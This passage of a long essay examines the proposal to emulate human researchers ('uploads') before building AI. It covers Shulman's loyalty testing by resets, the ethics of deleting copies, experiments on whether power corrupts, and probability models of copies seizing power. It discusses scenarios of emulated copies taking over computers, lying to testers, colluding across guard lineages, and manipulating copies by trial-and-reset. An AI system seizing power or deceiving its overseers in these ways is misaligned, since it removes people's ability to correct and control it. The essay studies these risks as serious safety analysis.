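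Shulman used war as his example. Two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will destroy the other completely, but retaliation will kill 90% of the attacker's own population. If the attackers are individuals who care about their own lives, each faces a 90% chance of death, which is a strong reason not to attack. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members is no worse than the deletions and replacements of an ordinary day, because it can build new hardware with the spoils and run the same saved states again. Its population would need to double a little more than three times to recover, which would take about ten weeks if it could double every three weeks.

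Deterrence between states depends on retaliation being a disaster for the attacker, so a superorganism whose members are ready to die would be harder to deter. It would differ less from a society of individuals if those individuals also had backups. Hanson noted in 1994 that upload soldiers with recent backups needn't fear death, and saw no clear military consequences beyond those of cheaper labour and rapid change. But a backup doesn't reassure someone who thinks the restored person would be somebody else, or who doubts that anyone will pay to restore it. The example also assumes that the superorganism wants what its enemy has. A superorganism that cared about the lives on the other side would have a good reason not to strike, even if its members were ready to die.

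Shulman also warned that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with copies of one saved emulation. There could be as many copies as other residents. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire or officials stopped believing in the regime, but regular resets would keep the copies as loyal after a century as they were on the first day. Shulman therefore counted permanent totalitarianism among the existential risks, meaning catastrophes that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

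The same officials could protect people by enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or a treaty between two states that don't trust each other. Shulman proposed inspection teams of copies from each side, who would watch for violations together and could each raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be public and too short to hide a code, and regular resets would stop them from carrying home military secrets. He hoped that careful selection, testing and cultivation of the first emulations would lead to superorganisms of this kind.

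A sponsor learns very little about a volunteer's aims from her readiness to be deleted, and that readiness may even be a warning sign. Someone who thinks being deleted is no worse than forgetting a party might delete other people's copies just as readily, including copies of people who consider it murder. A project would have to ask candidates both what they would accept for themselves and what they would refuse to do to others.

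### Whether it is wrong to make and delete copies

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation, Emma, by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers. The company spends millions of subjective years correcting her mind. It puts her in staged situations, erases her memory and returns her to her most productive states, then sells her labour. Bradley and Saad describe ten wrongs that the company might commit, from deception to exploitation, and two of them are directly relevant to a project that relies on short-lived copies.

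The first is wrongful creation. The company makes Emma for its own purposes and can foresee that it will harm her in ways that mostly don't benefit her. The second is wrongful destruction. Killing people ordinarily wrongs them, and the company can't plead self-defence when it deletes confused early versions of Emma, because they threaten nobody. Deleting a competent version because she might become dangerous resembles assassinating innocent scientists because of what their abilities might one day make possible. If she poses a greater danger than a scientist, the company is responsible, because it chose to create her.

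A defender could reply that deletion isn't killing if Relation R is what matters. In that case, the project's 12 million one-hour trials a year would erase a total of about 1,370 years of experience, an hour at a time, rather than cause 12 million deaths. But philosophers disagree too much about survival for a sponsor simply to assume the view that suits it.

Doubts about whether emulations are conscious don't settle the matter either. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1% chance that Emma has interests comparable to a human's. If deleting a being with such interests counts as a death, then at 1%, 12 million deletions amount to 120,000 expected deaths.

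Consent is probably the defender's best reply. Bradley and Saad doubt that consent could help the company, because Emma can't consent to the process that gives her the ability to consent, and the company deceives her throughout. An uploads-first project starts with an adult who already has values and can agree before the scan. This person can agree to deception in general terms, as patients in a medical trial agree that they may receive a placebo, and each copy will remember having agreed.

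This answers part of the objection. But the first attempts at emulation may produce damaged minds that suffer and can't consent. The volunteer would be consenting on behalf of someone who may be very unlike her, and she can't know what it is like to be an upload until one exists. As Bradley and Saad point out, consent at one time also doesn't guarantee consent later. A copy deleted after an hour has had little time to change its mind, but the project would have to ask a year-old copy for its consent again.

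It would be worse to design copies to agree to deletion. Bradley and Saad discuss Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft from a paper by Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, whose makers give it a deep desire to dive into the sun and collect data. If its mission is trivial, the probe lacks self-respect, and its makers may wrong it by giving it no chance to reconsider its values. Choosing a volunteer who already accepts deletion avoids much of this problem, but training her copies to accept it more readily, as Shulman suggested, would reintroduce it. *Superintelligence 18*, reading-group notes on Bostrom's 2014 book, mentions that people might select for digital workers who enjoy a life much like slavery.

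Another reply is that each copy has a good life, however short, and would otherwise not have existed. Bradley and Saad answer that benefits don't generally cancel wrongs. Supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch her, and giving later copies pleasant lives doesn't help earlier ones that suffered. This is a strong objection to a project that hurts its copies. It is weaker when a copy spends a pleasant hour on work it believes in and agrees to stop, because there may be no wrong to cancel.

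A sponsor could also argue that mistreating copies is a lesser evil than letting everyone die. Bradley and Saad reply that people have often committed atrocities against outsiders for the good of their own group, though they don't claim that mistreating copies could never be justified. Sponsors who excuse mistreatment by saying that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise win help to create the race they cite. The lesser-evil argument is stronger for a project trying to prevent human extinction than for a company selling labour, but its strength depends on the evidence that the project would reduce the danger.

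A project could avoid many of these disputes by storing copies instead of deleting them. At 8,000 terabytes each, Sandberg and Bostrom's lowest estimate, 12 million complete copies would take up 96 billion terabytes, but storing only each copy's differences from the shared saved state would take far less. Bradley and Saad object that backups add to the acts of creation that need justifying, and that somebody has to make sure nobody ever destroys the store. The project would also need a plan for waking the copies.

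Running retired copies slowly would be kinder than leaving them in storage, but it would take more processing. At a thousandth of ordinary speed, 12 million copies would use as much as 120 researchers running at a hundred times human speed, which is six times the number of specialists whose loyalty the trials were meant to check. A sponsor that promised every copy a retirement would have to run far fewer tests, or know its researchers well enough before the scan to need fewer.

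## Temptation by power

A sponsor may know a researcher well before the scan, but only as someone with an ordinary amount of power. Her copies could have far more. If they run at 100 times human speed and people inspect their work once a day, they have 100 subjective days to plan between inspections. They may also understand the most dangerous technology in the world better than anyone outside the project. The last premise of the argument for uploads-first is that the copies will keep serving the project's purpose despite this power.

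People who say that power corrupts may mean that it changes what someone wants, that it reveals what they already wanted, or that it lets them act on a mistaken belief that nobody can make them reconsider. These claims have different consequences for an emulated researcher who runs fast, has been copied, works in isolation, and has behaved well in every test.

If power changes people, the tests described the researcher accurately, but their results become outdated as she gets used to giving orders. If power only reveals motives people already had, she may have wanted power from the beginning and never had a chance worth taking.

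An emulated researcher who doesn't desire power might still seize it because she is certain, perhaps mistakenly, that she must. After 40 years of study, she might conclude that the sponsor's design will kill everyone, and that she can't explain why to people who think a hundred times more slowly than she does. She might be right, and she might then take control of the computers even though she had passed every test honestly.

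| | If power changes desires | If power reveals desires | If power frees mistaken certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of greatest danger | After long experience of command | At the first opportunity that seems real | When disaster seems close |
| Effect of restarting from the saved state | Undoes the change | None, because the saved state has the same desire | Erases the belief, and also the research behind it |
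| Likely behaviour of the other copies | Those without authority stay loyal | All want the same thing | Those who know the same research agree |
| Most useful test | Years of apparent authority | A chance to seize power that the copy believes is real | A persuasive but false case for a takeover |

All three claims can be true of one person. Econlib's *Power tends to corrupt*, a post about a column by Megan McArdle, describes how presidents and attorneys general use their power, assure themselves that they are using it for good, and come to want more. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?* adds that rulers take up random ideas because their yes-men approve, and considers this a good reason to have an official opposition. A researcher who works only with her own copies may have no yes-men, but the copies will tend to find her ideas convincing for the same reasons she does.

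### Why people might be wrong about their own motives

That comment was a response to an essay of 14 October 2008 in which Yudkowsky proposed an evolutionary explanation. Among our ancestors, someone who used power to take more wives and a larger share of the meat would have left more children. But nobody becomes chief by promising to do this, and people are imperfect liars. Natural selection could therefore have favoured people who sincerely believed that the old chief was corrupt and that they would rule better. Once in power, they would enjoy it and see the extra wives as a fair reward for their hard work.

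On this account, the young revolutionary has a disposition to enjoy and exploit power, but he has no hidden plan, and the disposition has no effect until he gets some power. A faithful emulation would have the same disposition. Its testers could read every thought it had and find no plot, because there would be none until it had real power.

Yudkowsky admitted that this might be a just-so story. He also pointed out that hunter-gatherer bands are fairly egalitarian and stop anyone from rising too far above the rest, so the story needs revising to fit the kinds of power found in them. Commenters suggested other explanations. One noted that tyrants and revolutionaries have usually fought hard for power, while kings who inherited it often left governing to their officials. History's worst rulers may therefore be a poor guide to how someone chosen for other reasons would behave, which is encouraging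 for a project that picks its own candidates.

Another commenter thought people could become corrupt just by doing what they have always done. Doing favours for friends makes a builder a good friend but makes a politician corrupt. Similarly, a researcher who quietly fixes her colleagues' mistakes without asking is only a little annoying in a laboratory of five people, but a thousand fast copies with the same habit could take over a project without wanting power.

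Yudkowsky thought people could resist the temptation, and described doing so himself. A reporter had written a hostile article about him, and while writing his own account of the experience, he realised that he could make the reporter look bad and nobody would stop him. He felt a rush of pleasure, recognised it as the temptation of power, and sat still for a few minutes until it faded. He still did not think that resisting the temptation made someone safe to rule, and said that such a person should look for ways to avoid seizing power, as George Washington did when he refused a crown.

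In a companion essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he asked what people should do if they are running on "corrupted hardware". If someone's brain evolved to make seizing power seem righteous, that feeling may be very little evidence that it is righteous. He suggested the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe".

Even a copy with good judgement can usually be wrong when it feels sure that it should seize power. Suppose it faces 100,000 situations in which it could seize power, and doing so would really be best in 100 of them. It recognises 90 of those, but it also wrongly concludes that a takeover is best in 5% of the others, or 4,995 cases. When it feels sure that it should seize power, it is right less than 2% of the time. It would do far better to follow the rule against seizing power, even though it would sometimes fail to act when it should.

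*Ethical Injunctions*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, describes this kind of rule as protecting people from their own cleverness. Someone who breaks such a rule may get away with it once or twice and then lose more than they gained.

The rule is hard to reconcile with some versions of uploads-first. If the copies find that nobody can build AI safely yet, somebody has to stop everyone from trying, and the copies may be the only ones who can. Yudkowsky allowed that a person might have no ethical choice except to take power, but thought anyone who claimed this should face a great deal of scepticism. Copies racing to prevent a disaster would have an unusually good argument that they were the exception. They could be right, but people would expect mistaken copies to make the same argument.

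### Values in situations nobody has faced before

In 2012, Wei Dai hoped that emulation would give safety researchers a fairer race. Dai later warned that if people gain a lot of power very quickly, or find themselves in completely new situations, their values may no longer apply or may give essentially random answers, even without greed or self-deception. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a human to a badly designed AI that has only "passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs".

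An upload would leave that narrow range on its first day. No human has lived for centuries among colleagues with the same childhood, or had to decide what they owe to a copy of themselves that is an hour older. Evolution might explain why people in power favour themselves, but the kind of failure Dai describes could change a copy's behaviour in any direction. The copy might become cruel, or so self-denying that it obeyed a sponsor it should have resisted.

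One reader asked how a person's values could be wrong if those values are the standard. One possible answer is that she would reject her conclusion if she thought about it for longer. Another is that her conclusion might depend on something that shouldn't matter, such as the order in which she heard the arguments. A project with saved states could test for this by giving a hundred copies the same arguments in different orders. If half favoured a takeover and half opposed it, the sponsor would have reason not to rely on any of them.

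An AI researcher who replied to Dai thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can notice that a situation is strange and reason about it explicitly. The researcher thought this had worked well in environments very different from those of our ancestors. Dai agreed that reasoning and intuition can check each other, but said that both can be wrong in the same way, or one can be confident enough to override the other. Nazism and cults might be examples of people exploiting this weakness in others. Dai also suspected that careful reasoning reaches the right answer only after a long time, and perhaps only for the few people who are especially good at it.

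Fast uploads would have a long time to think, and a project could choose people who reason well. But saved states would also help anyone who wanted to manipulate the uploads. A thief with a stolen file could use the method Shulman proposed for testing loyalty, trying thousands of arguments on copies of a researcher and resetting them after each failure until an argument worked. The thief could then send that argument to the copies at work.

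Dai also worried that most people don't try to work out what is right the way moral philosophers do. Dai suggested, drawing on a book by Will Storr, that people mostly use morality to gain status among those around them. Copies isolated from everyone else would seek status from each other, and after a few centuries they might admire conduct that would horrify their original. A commenter replied that nearly everyone, including moral philosophers, seeks status, but that most people also care somewhat about the happiness of others.

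In 2025, Dai raised concerns about the proposal to align AI by training an imitation on someone's brain data. Dai preferred to pause AI for decades while people worked out how to do philosophy reliably. Uploading carefully selected people seemed somewhat acceptable to Dai but a lot scarier than a pause, partly because power corrupts and partly because even good reasoning might lead people to selfish values.

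The proposal's author suggested choosing the first few batches of uploads for their competence in philosophy, so that they wouldn't make a mistake permanent. Dai answered that such people would be unrepresentative (they would more often be atheists, for example) and that many others would oppose the plan for that reason. The author also thought that governing an emulated society well would be a serious challenge but could prevent the worst abuses, and was more concerned about extinction than about losing 10% or 20% of the future's potential value. The author said that, if uploaded, they would probably upload many like-minded people next and would not try to rule alone. There is no reason to doubt this, but if Yudkowsky's account is right, people who later become tyrants can be just as sincere beforehand.

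### Experiments on power and conduct

The Singularity Institute asked a researcher to survey what psychologists knew about people in power, and the researcher said one reason for the survey was the question of how powerful uploads might behave. Much of the evidence came from small samples of students, often in experiments that only asked people to remember or imagine having power. It is also hard to learn how power changes people by studying those who hold it in real life, because people who are already corrupt may be more likely to seek it.

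*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided both problems by giving people real power at random. The first experiment had 478 students at a Swiss business school, 162 of whom became leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with anonymous followers in the same room, who had no say. A leader could accept the default division, give up a few points to raise the followers' pay, or take 50 extra points, which cost the followers 60 in total. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and cost the followers 180. The table shows the estimated chance that a leader chose one of the harmful options.

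| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

These figures don't show that power changed anyone's character. Leaders with three followers could take the same 50 points, but each follower lost only 20 instead of 60, and taking a little from three people may feel less bad than taking a lot from one. The fourth option also tripled the prize. The results might mean only that more people give in when the temptation is larger and the harm is spread more thinly. That would still be worrying for an uploads-first project, since control of the world's most powerful technology is an enormous prize and the harm could be spread over billions of strangers.

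In the second experiment, 168 leaders made 15 decisions each, in three stages of five. Beforehand, everyone said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the harmful option. The leaders saw this result. They all began with one follower and three options. Bendahan and colleagues then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders two more followers in the second stage and the fourth option in the third.

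Leaders who gained power were much more likely to break their own rule. Among those who had not endorsed the harmful option, 54 of the 67 who gained power chose it at least once in the last two stages, compared with 50 of the 94 whose power stayed the same. The estimated chance that a leader who gained power would choose harmfully in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% at first to 25% after the extra followers arrived, then to 39% when the fourth option raised the prize. For the other leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%.

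Leaders who scored higher for honesty on a personality questionnaire made fewer harmful choices at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of more power. This is a problem for a project that relies on personality tests. The effect of power was more than twice as large in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low levels. Building on this result, Mead (2018) proposed that power might corrupt people by making them more narcissistic, particularly by making them feel entitled.

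*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, gives more support to the idea that power reveals what people are already like. They studied moral identity, which is roughly how much being moral matters to someone's sense of who they are. In a survey of working adults and in a laboratory experiment, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. Feeling powerful seemed to make people with a strong moral identity more aware of moral issues and people with a weak one less aware of them.

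If that is right, power might improve the researchers in a project that chose them well. It isn't clear how to reconcile this with the finding that honesty gave no protection. Moral identity may matter more than honesty, or people may find it easier to live up to their moral identity when they merely feel powerful than when they can take a large payment in every round. In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the research, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) argue that power often makes people feel entitled but also frees them to express themselves, so its effects may depend on the person.

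*Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019) found that leaders with more followers reasoned about moral questions in a less principled way, while leaders with more options behaved more selfishly. A copy in charge of hundreds of others would have many followers even if its instructions left it few options. *Compliant sinners, obstinate saints* (2013) proposes that power makes people focus on themselves, follow their own preferences and ignore the influence of others, whether good or bad. A powerful copy might therefore resist a corrupt sponsor but also be harder to correct.

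A project can't avoid the problem just by keeping its copies weak. *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* links lower power to more lying to look good, and a copy that must impress its testers to get more running time would have a strong reason to lie.

Some related findings have not held up well. Several studies had suggested that people of higher social class behave less ethically. Korndörfer, Schmukle and Egloff (2015) mostly found the opposite in eight studies with large, representative samples. People of higher class gave a larger share of their income to charity and volunteered more, and in a game with 1,421 players they were more trusting and more trustworthy. Class isn't the same as power over other people, but the result is a reason to be careful with small experiments.

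Like a fast upload, a laboratory dictator has wide discretion and is hard to retaliate against. But the students had no cause to serve, were in charge only briefly, and were not the kind of people a project would choose after years of acquaintance. Most importantly, the experimenters watched how the students used the power they were given, but did not test whether they would break the rules to get more. We can also learn very little from the games about mistaken certainty, because no student could have believed that taking another 50 points would prevent a catastrophe.

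### A hundred copies for 400 years

Even if a project chose someone very resistant to temptation, it would be relying on that resistance many times over. Suppose each copy has a 0.01% chance per subjective year of turning to seize power. This number is an illustration and doesn't come from any experiment. Over 400 subjective years, which take four calendar years at a hundred times human speed, one copy has about a 4% chance of turning. If 100 copies work for that long and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one turns is:

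1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(100 × 400) ≈ 98%

To get this down to 1%, the yearly chance for each copy would have to be about one in four million. No feasible test could establish that, because the testers would need about 12 million years of good behaviour to be 95% confident, which is 300 times the experience the copies would accumulate in the whole project.

But the chances wouldn't be independent, because the copies start out as the same person. At the opposite extreme, either all of them become disloyal or none do. The chance of any betrayal is then only 4%, but all 100 would take part in it.

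| | Independent copies | Copies that all hold or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one turns | 98% | 4% |
| Chance that more than half turn | Almost zero | 4% |
| Average number that turn | 4 | 4 |

Which of these is worse depends on the project. If one copy could seize power alone, perhaps by sending itself to an outside computer, the independent copies are far more dangerous. They are much safer if a takeover needs many copies to cooperate, because each traitor would be working among loyal colleagues.

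Real copies would fall somewhere in between, and how similarly they respond would depend on the temptation. Copies that had worked different jobs for 50 years might respond differently to a bribe, but they would probably respond alike if they all read the same proof that the sponsor's design is fatal. Adding more copies of one person as guards would then do little good, because a guard convinced by the argument for a takeover would have no reason to report it.

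### Guards from rival lineages

Shulman's joint inspection teams, whose members can each raise the alarm if someone breaks a treaty, could also help with this problem. Each team would include members of rival lineages, each lineage being a group of copies descended from one person. In Shulman's version, the team runs inside a program whose code anyone can inspect, so each side can see that nobody has tampered with its members. The members all examine the same sensory feeds.

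Suppose each guard has a 10% chance of going along with a takeover. The chance that three guards all go along with it is 10% if they always behave alike, but only 0.1% if they come from independent lineages. If there is also a 2% chance that the copies will discover an argument that persuades everyone, the total for the three independent guards rises to about 2.1%, and adding a fourth or fifth lineage would hardly reduce it.

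An uploads-first project might come close to this situation if it chose only AI safety researchers. The researchers could come from different countries and dislike each other, but still have read the same books and share the same fears about AI. A judge or a trade unionist might be a more useful guard, even if they needed years of subjective time to follow the research.

Two lineages that would each report the other for seizing power alone might also agree to share it. Shulman's limits on communication would make a secret deal harder to arrange, though guards who watch the same events for years may come to understand each other without saying much.

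An alarm also has to reach someone who can act in time. If a human board takes one day to respond, the copies have 100 subjective days to finish what they started. The board could let guards pause the whole project automatically, but a rival could then easily slow it down, and honest mistakes would also cause pauses. If guards from ten lineages each raise a false alarm in 1% of subjective weeks, about 500 subjective weeks in every calendar year would include a false alarm.

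It may also be hard to find suitable rivals. A project with a four-year lead might own the only uploads in the world. It could invite other governments to nominate people for scanning, but this would let them into its most secret work. Resets would only partly reassure a sponsor who feared leaks.

Shulman expected that people could extend these arrangements until many groups of emulations formed a single world order. He thought the ability to make copies with stable, matching values increased the danger of a world order with bad values but reduced the danger of uncontrolled competition. Mixed teams could stop one lineage from ruling everyone, but they would not protect people whose interests no lineage represents.

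### Trustworthy people and AI with unknown values

Many people hold power without abusing it. Surgeons and pilots have power over other people's lives, and very few set out to harm anyone. Even in the Swiss experiment, with anonymity and money on offer, 13 of the 67 leaders who gained power kept to what they had said a responsible leader should do. A project needs only a few people like that, and it could look for candidates who have given up power when they could have kept it. However, Yudkowsky said in reply to a comment that we can praise people for refusing power on particular occasions without trusting them to be good tyrants.

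The alternative to a corruptible person may also be worse. Yudkowsky argued that the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific biological adaptation and would not appear by itself in a "Friendly" AI. A commenter objected that the tendency might result from general features of competition, in which case competing AIs could develop it too. More importantly for uploads-first, a Friendly AI is one whose makers have already given it good values, and supporters want emulations because nobody knows how to do that.

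So it may be fairest to compare uploads with an AI that has no human weakness for power but might want almost anything. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* allows that AI systems with strange motives could be reliable enough, just as image classifiers can be useful without seeing as people do. But it also says that it "seems extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs to reject power over us if they are smarter than humans and have alien drives. Dai has suggested that AI might eventually let us transfer power from people, who are probably unsafe, to systems designed from the start to be safe. This might be a good reason not to leave uploads in charge forever, but it doesn't help a project that has to choose before anyone can build such a system.

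Suppose the uploads have a 4% chance of seizing power, as in the example with identical copies, and the only alternative is an AI with a 20% chance. The uploads are then the better choice unless a takeover by them would be more than five times as bad. People who think any human ruler would be better than extinction will find the choice easy. Dai is less sure, and has written about feeling, in part, more scared of many futures in which people have solved alignment than of an AI that simply wipes out life, because people with the resources of whole galaxies could do terrible things with them.

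A commenter replied that a reasonable agreement among people could at least give each person a private utopia. Some of these might not be very nice, but nobody could put an existing person into one without that person's consent, and the commenter thought most people would much prefer this to extinction. But such an agreement depends on people having enough power to bargain, and a copy that had already seized control wouldn't need to bargain with anyone.

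## How the proposal was judged and why it was set aside

The choice between a corruptible upload and an AI with unknown values arises only if the upload can be built in time. Assessments of the uploads-first strategy written between 2009 and 2026 dealt less with whether emulated researchers would stay loyal than with which technology would come first and how emulation research would affect AI development in the meantime.

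### The workshops of 2009 and 2011

The informal poll Salamon recalled was held in 2009 at a workshop of the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence. Most participants thought emulation was the safer route, but a person could think so and still doubt that it would come first, or worry that trying to build it would produce something worse.

Opinion was divided on whether emulation would arrive first. In January 2011, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute conducted a survey on how closely the first human-level machine intelligence would resemble a human brain. Of the 32 respondents, eight expected something extremely close to biology, such as an emulation, twelve expected a system substantially inspired by the brain, and twelve expected a completely artificial one. The sample was too small to distinguish this result statistically from an even split, but three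 quarters of the respondents expected something other than emulation.

After the 2011 summit, the Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop, which Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote up. The participants estimated a roughly 14% chance of a good outcome if de novo AI came first. Even so, their collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate emulation. Salamon and Muehlhauser acknowledged many shortcomings in how the workshop gathered its estimates, so the 14% is better evidence of how worried the participants were than of the actual odds.

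They expected neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any person, to arrive before emulation. A reader of the write-up couldn't see why. The reader accepted that engineers would have models of single neurons before models of whole brains, but said that getting from neurons to intelligence might be as hard as getting there from transistors. Someone replied that evolution had already optimised neurons for building intelligence, and that the brain shows how to put them together. Some parts of the brain are also simpler than others, so researchers will probably be able to simulate those first.

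The participants used timing as the tiebreaker. Pushing emulation technology forward would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) sooner, and they thought an earlier arrival made a good outcome less likely, all else being equal.

This argument is weaker if emulation does come first. Suppose the push brings everything forward by five years (an invented figure). Uploads running at a hundred times human speed would make up the lost five years in about 18 days. If the push produces neuromorphic AI instead, safety researchers lose the five years and have no uploads to make them up. So the argument about timing depends largely on the one about neuromorphic AI.

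Wei Dai asked whether the same reasoning meant that humanity shouldn't accelerate de novo AI either, and a member of the Institute agreed that it did. Dai also read the advice as allowing particular topics within emulation research to be sped up. Dai guessed that more topics would be safe to pursue there than in AI theory, but knew much less about emulation. Dai was more pessimistic than the workshop about de novo AI, and wondered whether its 14% estimate included partial successes, such as an AI that fills the universe with pleasure and nothing else.

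The Institute member said in the same discussion that almost none of the Institute's strategy work was public, but that much of it would appear in a book Bostrom was writing.

### Bostrom on spillover and the second transition

Extracts from Bostrom's 2014 book in *brain emulation*, an online index of passages from books, show why he was cautious about promoting the technology. Someone confident that emulation will arrive before AI anyway has no reason to hurry it, because a later arrival leaves more time for work on control. And even someone who wants emulation as soon as possible can't assume that funding will produce it, because the result may be neuromorphic AI instead.

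In his 2014 article for The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom wrote that neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before even a crude emulation. He considered this route undesirable because it could succeed without anyone fully understanding what they had built. He thought a mathematical approach would be more likely to force programmers to understand their system, just as a student learns more by working out answers than by copying a classmate's.

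His other objection applies even if emulation works and nobody comes to harm. De novo AI is ultimately more powerful, so a world with emulations still faces a second transition, from emulations to AI, and Bostrom counted the risks of both. Salamon had also said that a world of emulations wouldn't last, but she thought emulations would mainly help people get through what came next.

*Superintelligence 27*, the 2015 reading-group notes on this chapter, gives his reasons for thinking the second transition might be the easier one. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the arrival of AI would be less explosive. They would also differ less from the AI they had to control than ordinary people would. Whoever led in emulation might also gain a longer lead, which would give them time to develop AI undisturbed.

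The notes also list three supposed advantages of emulations over AI, along with Bostrom's doubts about each:

| Supposed advantage | Bostrom's doubt |
|---|---|
| People understand better how emulations will perform | They understand modified emulations less well, and engineers can design an AI to be understood |
| Emulations inherit human values | This may require a more accurate copy than useful work does, and people are often not very nice |
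| The change would be slower and easier to control | It isn't clear why it would be slower, and a slow change makes it likelier that several powers compete |

One reader took the doubt about human nature seriously and suggested looking at elephants, which are intelligent and don't hunt or make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that the balance was unclear once one added the second. A rough calculation, which isn't his, shows how the two objections combine. Suppose that without a push for emulation, de novo AI comes first and ends well 14% of the time, as the 2011 workshop guessed. With a push, emulation comes first with probability q, and otherwise neuromorphic AI does. Let n be the chance that neuromorphic AI ends well, s₁ the chance of getting safely through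 the arrival of emulations, and s₂ the chance of then getting safely through the second transition. The chance of a good outcome with a push is:

q × s₁ × s₂ + (1 − q) × n

If n is 5%, s₁ is 90% and s₂ is one in three, the push is worthwhile only when q is above about 36%. If emulations make the second transition no safer than it would have been without them, s₂ is 14%. The chance of getting through both transitions is then less than 13%, which is lower than the 14% chance without the push, so the push does harm even if it is certain to produce emulations.

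Bostrom thought the case for promoting emulation was stronger for people who:

- are pessimistic that humans will solve the problem of controlling AI
- worry less about neuromorphic AI, the second transition and competition among several powers
- expect emulation and AI to become possible at about the same time
- would like superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late

The third condition matters because a push can change which technology comes first only if the two would otherwise arrive close together. Around this time, Sandberg estimated a 50% chance that emulation would arrive by 2064. Someone who expected AI by 2040 would have needed to speed up emulation by decades.

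In 2017, Daniel Eth compared de novo AI, neuromorphic AI and emulation, and took a more favourable view of emulation. He followed Bostrom in ranking neuromorphic AI as the least safe, since it would be messier than a designed system and would lack human safeguards such as compassion. But he argued that getting emulation before de novo AI would be better, even allowing for a second transition, because emulations could develop the AI more safely than biological humans could. He also suggested that nanoscale neural probes, which record inside the brain, might favour emulation.

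Eth's argument depends on finding research that helps emulation more than it helps neuromorphic AI. The careers charity 80,000 Hours set a similar condition on its page *Whole brain emulation*. It thought emulation research could be extremely valuable for people who are pessimistic about other forms of AI, provided that it makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. It also said it knew of nobody working full time on whether to pursue the idea.

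### The revival of 2023

Davidad's plan revived the idea in 2023, when many people had come to expect powerful AI much sooner. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser saw it as a third way to help AI go well, besides the existing efforts to slow AI down or make safety researchers more productive. The plan would run the researchers themselves faster, as uploads. Davidad had called it the first concrete plan he had seen that might produce human uploads before 2040, given unlimited funding.

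During the dialogue, davidad was asked for a cost and worked one out. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with a gel until small features are visible. Expanding it elevenfold in every direction increases the volume 1,331 times, to about 1.9 cubic metres. The table gives davidad's estimates for scanning the expanded tissue in ten years, either with light-sheet microscopes, which use visible light, or with X-rays from a particle accelerator.

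| | Light-sheet microscopes | X-ray beamlines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one machine | 10,000 cubic micrometres a second | One cubic millimetre a minute |
| Machine time needed | About 6 million years | About 3,000 years |
| Machines needed for a ten-year scan | 600,000 | 300 |
| Price of each machine | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Total | $120 billion | $3 billion |

The X-ray figure assumes that engineers can make the machines ten times faster. Without this improvement, the total would be about $30 billion. X-rays also can't tell many kinds of protein apart by colour, as light microscopes can, so the X-ray route works only if researchers can infer the proteins from the shapes of the cells. Davidad thought there was about a 70% chance that membrane proteins would be a serious obstacle.

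Neither total includes research or running costs. On the other hand, the 600,000 microscopes would not all cost as much as the first. A participant calculated that if the price fell by a fifth with every doubling of production, each microscope in the last batch would cost about 1.4% of the initial price. At one per square metre, the microscopes would fill a floor 780 metres on each side, about the size of Tesla's factory in Nevada.

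Critics in the comments saw bigger problems than scanning. One estimated that running a single upload would take 300,000 times the processing needed to run GPT-4, or about $30 billion of the AI chips then in use, and thought nobody could connect and cool that many chips as one machine. Even a specialised design might cost $3 billion per upload, more than employing a hundred people in an office. The same commenter thought 2040 was too late, because by the time anyone had the computers or the understanding of the brain to run uploads, somebody else would probably have used them to build something that outpaced the uploads.

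Davidad wrote in the comments that he was "not in fact pursuing uploading these days", partly because he doubted that it would avert disaster. By then he was working on a different plan, with a smaller budget than the billion dollars the organiser had invited him to imagine spending.

He gave the uploads' limited usefulness as his reason for withdrawing, and that reason would apply even if the scan were free. He didn't explain in the thread what the uploads would fail to do.

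### How far emulation has got

In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the main obstacle is a shortage of good experimental data, not of hardware or algorithms. MxSchons GmbH, which coordinated the work, pointed out in its press summary that nobody had recorded the activity of any animal's full brain at the level of single neurons.

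Mapping the wiring has gone better. Mapping one neuron cost about $16,000 in 1986 and may cost about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping the wiring of a human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, would cost about $86 billion. Recording has improved too, and scientists can now capture about 100 times as many neurons at once as they could 25 years ago, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. But *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between how much wiring researchers can map and how much activity they can record.

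Zanichelli and colleagues thought it might be possible within the decade to faithfully emulate animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, for a few hundred million dollars at most. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a human about a million times as many.

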